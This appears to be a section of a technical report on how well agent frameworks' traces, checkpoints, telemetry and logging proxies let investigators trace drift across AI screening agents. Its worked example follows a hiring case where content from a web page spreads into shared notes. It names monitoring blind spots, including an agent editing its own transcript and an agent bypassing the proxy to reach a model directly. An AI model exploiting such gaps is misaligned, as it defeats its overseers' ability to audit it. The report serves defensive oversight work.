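Wang and colleagues count a log as recording inputs and results only if it contains the content itself, not just identifiers, timestamps and status codes. OpenAI's exported response spans and Microsoft's default traces both fail this test, though a dashboard may show a long, detailed list of calls for either.

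The agent names in a trace can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's handoff span identifies agents only by name, so two agents called "screener" would look like one. In Claude telemetry, every agent appears as "claude-code" unless the operator renames it. Session identifiers distinguish sessions, but the investigator would have to work out which agent each session belonged to.

### Updates to the framework

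A new version of the framework can itself be a shared cause. OpenAI (2026) lists 80 versions of its SDK between January 6 and November 24, 2026, and some earlier and later changes to defaults affected what agents read or how they reasoned. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* gives several examples:

- Version 0.6.0, from November 2025, packed the conversation before a handoff into a single message for the next agent. Version 0.7.0 stopped doing this by default about nine weeks later.
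- Version 0.7.0 also changed the default reasoning effort for two models from "low" to "none".
- From version 0.8.0, when certain tools failed, the SDK could show the model an error message by default instead of stopping the run.

An upgrade like this could change how all four screening agents behave even if nobody had edited a prompt or switched models. If the agents restarted at different times, the change could look as if it had spread from one agent to another, as it could with a new prompt. OpenAI's spans for agents, model calls and handoffs do not have a field for the SDK version, but the operator can add it to the trace's metadata. If it is missing, an investigator can look for the upgrade date in the company's deployment records.

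### How far the defaults would take the investigator

In the hiring case, A read web page p and wrote note n7. B read n7 and wrote rationale r3, and the other agents read r3. Suppose first that the company uses Microsoft Agent Framework with the default settings from June 2026.

The investigator would have the daily rejections from the company's own database, and n7 and r3 if they are still in the shared memory. The investigator would not have read records or a copy of page p, so B would again look like the origin.

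Tracing without text would help a little. The trace would show that B used its memory tool on the morning of day 2, before its rejections rose. If the memory held 200 notes at the time, B could have read any of them. With ENABLE_SENSITIVE_DATA turned on, the span for the tool call contains the text of n7 and the span for the model call contains the prompt.

Microsoft advises operators to use that setting only in development and testing, because it can expose users' information. The advice is reasonable for job applications, but a company that follows it will have no text from production, where a drift is most likely to matter. The company could instead keep the text in separate storage that only a few people can open.

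The OpenAI Agents SDK's default trace might be enough. Suppose A and B open web pages and read and write notes with *function tools*, which the company's own software runs. The spans for these tools contain their inputs and outputs. The investigator could find the words of n7 in the result of B's tool call on day 2, and then in A's call to save the note on day 1. An earlier span in A's trace would contain the text of page p.

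The SDK doesn't make this connection. A's run and B's run are separate traces, so the investigator has to join them by searching for matching text. If the memory tool included each note's identifier in its results, the search would be quicker and the investigator could tell apart two notes with the same wording.

Three ordinary choices by the company could break the path:

- **The software puts notes straight into the prompt.** No tool call then shows that B read n7, and a response span exports only an identifier.
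- **A uses a search tool on OpenAI's servers.** No function span would then hold the text of page p.
- **The company has a Zero Data Retention policy.** It might well choose one to protect its applicants, and it would then have no trace on OpenAI's servers.

The company can fix the first problem with a custom *trace processor*, which is code that receives each span during the run. In the source code, the response span includes the model's input, with a comment that OpenAI's own processors don't use it but others can. The company can use the function add_trace_processor to save that input in its own storage. It should also save each agent's instructions, since the agent span lacks them. *Tracing* doesn't state whether custom processors still work under a Zero Data Retention policy, so a company with such a policy should test this before relying on them.

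### A checkpoint is not a record of what happened

A recovery checkpoint holds what an agent needs to continue, but investigating drift requires a record of what the agent read and did, including material it no longer needs. LangChain's *Checkpointers* lists the uses of checkpoints as human approval, debugging from an earlier step, recovery from faults and memory of a conversation. Debugging is the closest of these to an investigation, but its aim is usually to get a run working.

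The two kinds of record can differ greatly in size. When a Claude session's context fills up, the SDK replaces earlier turns with a summary. In Anthropic's example, a session has 503 raw entries, but the function that returns its messages gives only the 18 that the agent would see if someone resumed the session.

Suppose B had read n7 in the part that the SDK later summarized. The 18 messages might not contain the note, so an investigator who looked only at them could conclude that B never read it. The raw entries would show that it did. The 18 messages are still evidence, because they were all that B's model had after the summary. If B kept rejecting applicants with gaps, the investigator would need to know whether the summary had kept the advice in n7.

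Checkpoints can also leave out material that agents share. A LangGraph checkpoint contains the state of one thread, but shared notes are kept separately in the store. Suppose a manager corrects n7 in the store on day 5. If the investigator then restores B's thread to the morning of day 2 and lets it continue, B will read the corrected note, and n7 will appear to have little effect. The investigator has to restore the old note separately.

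Another problem is when the frameworks save state. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every *super-step*, a round in which one or more parts of the application run. If B reads n7 and judges an applicant in the same round, the investigator can't restart between the two. In the OpenAI SDK, saved state is for runs that pause until a person approves an action, according to OpenAI's *Results and state*. Since version 0.14.0, that state can include the agent's sandbox, its isolated workspace, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.0*. The screening agents don't wait for approval, so the company would probably have no saved state from day 2.

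Using a checkpoint can damage the evidence or spoil the replay. The Claude Agent SDK has several traps of this kind:

- Resuming a session adds new entries to it. The investigator should copy the transcript first and work on a fork, a new session that starts with the same history.
- A fork copies the conversation but not the files. If a test replay and a placebo replay run in the same folder, each can read what the other has written. Each replay needs its own copy of the folder.
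- The SDK gives a fork new session and message identifiers. Its hash will differ from the original's even if every word is the same.
- When someone resumes a session from external storage, sub-agents' transcripts come back only if the storage software can list them.

The SDK can also back up files, but not while storing transcripts externally. It stops at startup if the operator enables both. An operator who wants transcripts on another machine therefore has to copy the workspace another way, such as with snapshots of the whole disk.

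### Gaps and changes in the saved files

An agent that can run commands may be able to edit its own transcript, because the file is stored on the same computer by default. Copying entries to another machine protects those already sent. Anthropic's interface for external storage requires only two functions, one to add entries and one to load them, so the operator can leave out the optional delete function. The operator should also keep the storage password away from the agent, because the agent's process inherits the application's environment variables by default.

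The copy in external storage may have gaps. If the storage rejects a batch of entries, the SDK makes up to three attempts, then drops the batch and continues the run. It doesn't retry calls that time out. The local disk usually still has the complete transcript, but the SDK deletes the local file after a session that was resumed from external storage, so any dropped batch is lost for good. The SDK issues a "mirror_error" message when it drops entries, so the operator should save these messages with the transcripts.

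Telemetry can fail without any such warning. If the monitoring service is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the SDK discards the data. The SDK sends traces every five seconds by default, so a process that crashes loses any traces it hasn't sent. A gap in telemetry is therefore poor evidence that an agent was idle, especially just before a crash.

### Collecting from outside the framework

A *logging proxy* avoids many of these differences between frameworks. It is a program that relays every request and reply between the agents and the model provider and keeps a copy of each. Chen and colleagues collected the inputs for TraceElephant this way. The copy contains what the software sent to the model, including the instructions and any tool result the framework had shortened. If the proxy runs on its own machine, the agents can't edit what it saved.

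A proxy could recover the whole path in the hiring case. Page p would appear in a request from A, because the framework sends tool results to the model in the next request. The words of n7 would appear in the model's reply, as part of the call to save the note, and again in B's request the next morning. r3 would appear in a reply to B and then in requests from C, D and A. The proxy could recover this path even if the software puts notes straight into the prompt.

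The proxy has blind spots of its own:

- **History on the provider's side.** OpenAI offers *server-managed state*, as OpenAI calls it, in which its servers keep the conversation. A request may then contain only the newest message and a reference to the rest.
- **Tools on the provider's side.** When OpenAI's servers call a tool directly, the exchange between them doesn't pass through the company's proxy.
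- **Identity.** If all four agents use the same account, their requests look alike. The company's software has to add an agent identifier to each one.
- **Ways around it.** An agent with internet access and a key of its own could contact a model directly. The company can reduce this risk by blocking all other routes to model providers.
- **Effects on files.** The proxy records the command that a model asked for, but not what the command changed.

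System-level tracing covers the last of these. AgentSight's probes record which programs an agent starts and which files it opens, and they capture its traffic with the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts it. The 2025 AgentSight paper reports that this slowed agents by less than 3%, which is less than 18 seconds on a ten-minute task. That slowdown is small enough for continuous use, though a test on a few tasks may not represent a busy server with hundreds of agents.

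The operating system records events but not their meaning. Its records may show that B's process opened the file containing n7, but only the request to the model shows whether the note's text reached B's context. If the notes are in a database on another computer, the probes record network traffic instead of a file being opened. If all four agents run inside one process, as some frameworks allow, the operating system treats them as a single program. The company would then need to run each agent in its own process or match events to agents by time and content.

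A proxy with an agent identifier on each request would help the screening company most for the least effort. If each request carried the full history, the proxy would record the path from p to n7 to r3 with any framework. It wouldn't restore B's files for a replay, so the company would still need snapshots of the workspace and shared memory. Taking them every morning before the agents start would be enough to return B to the point just before it read the note.
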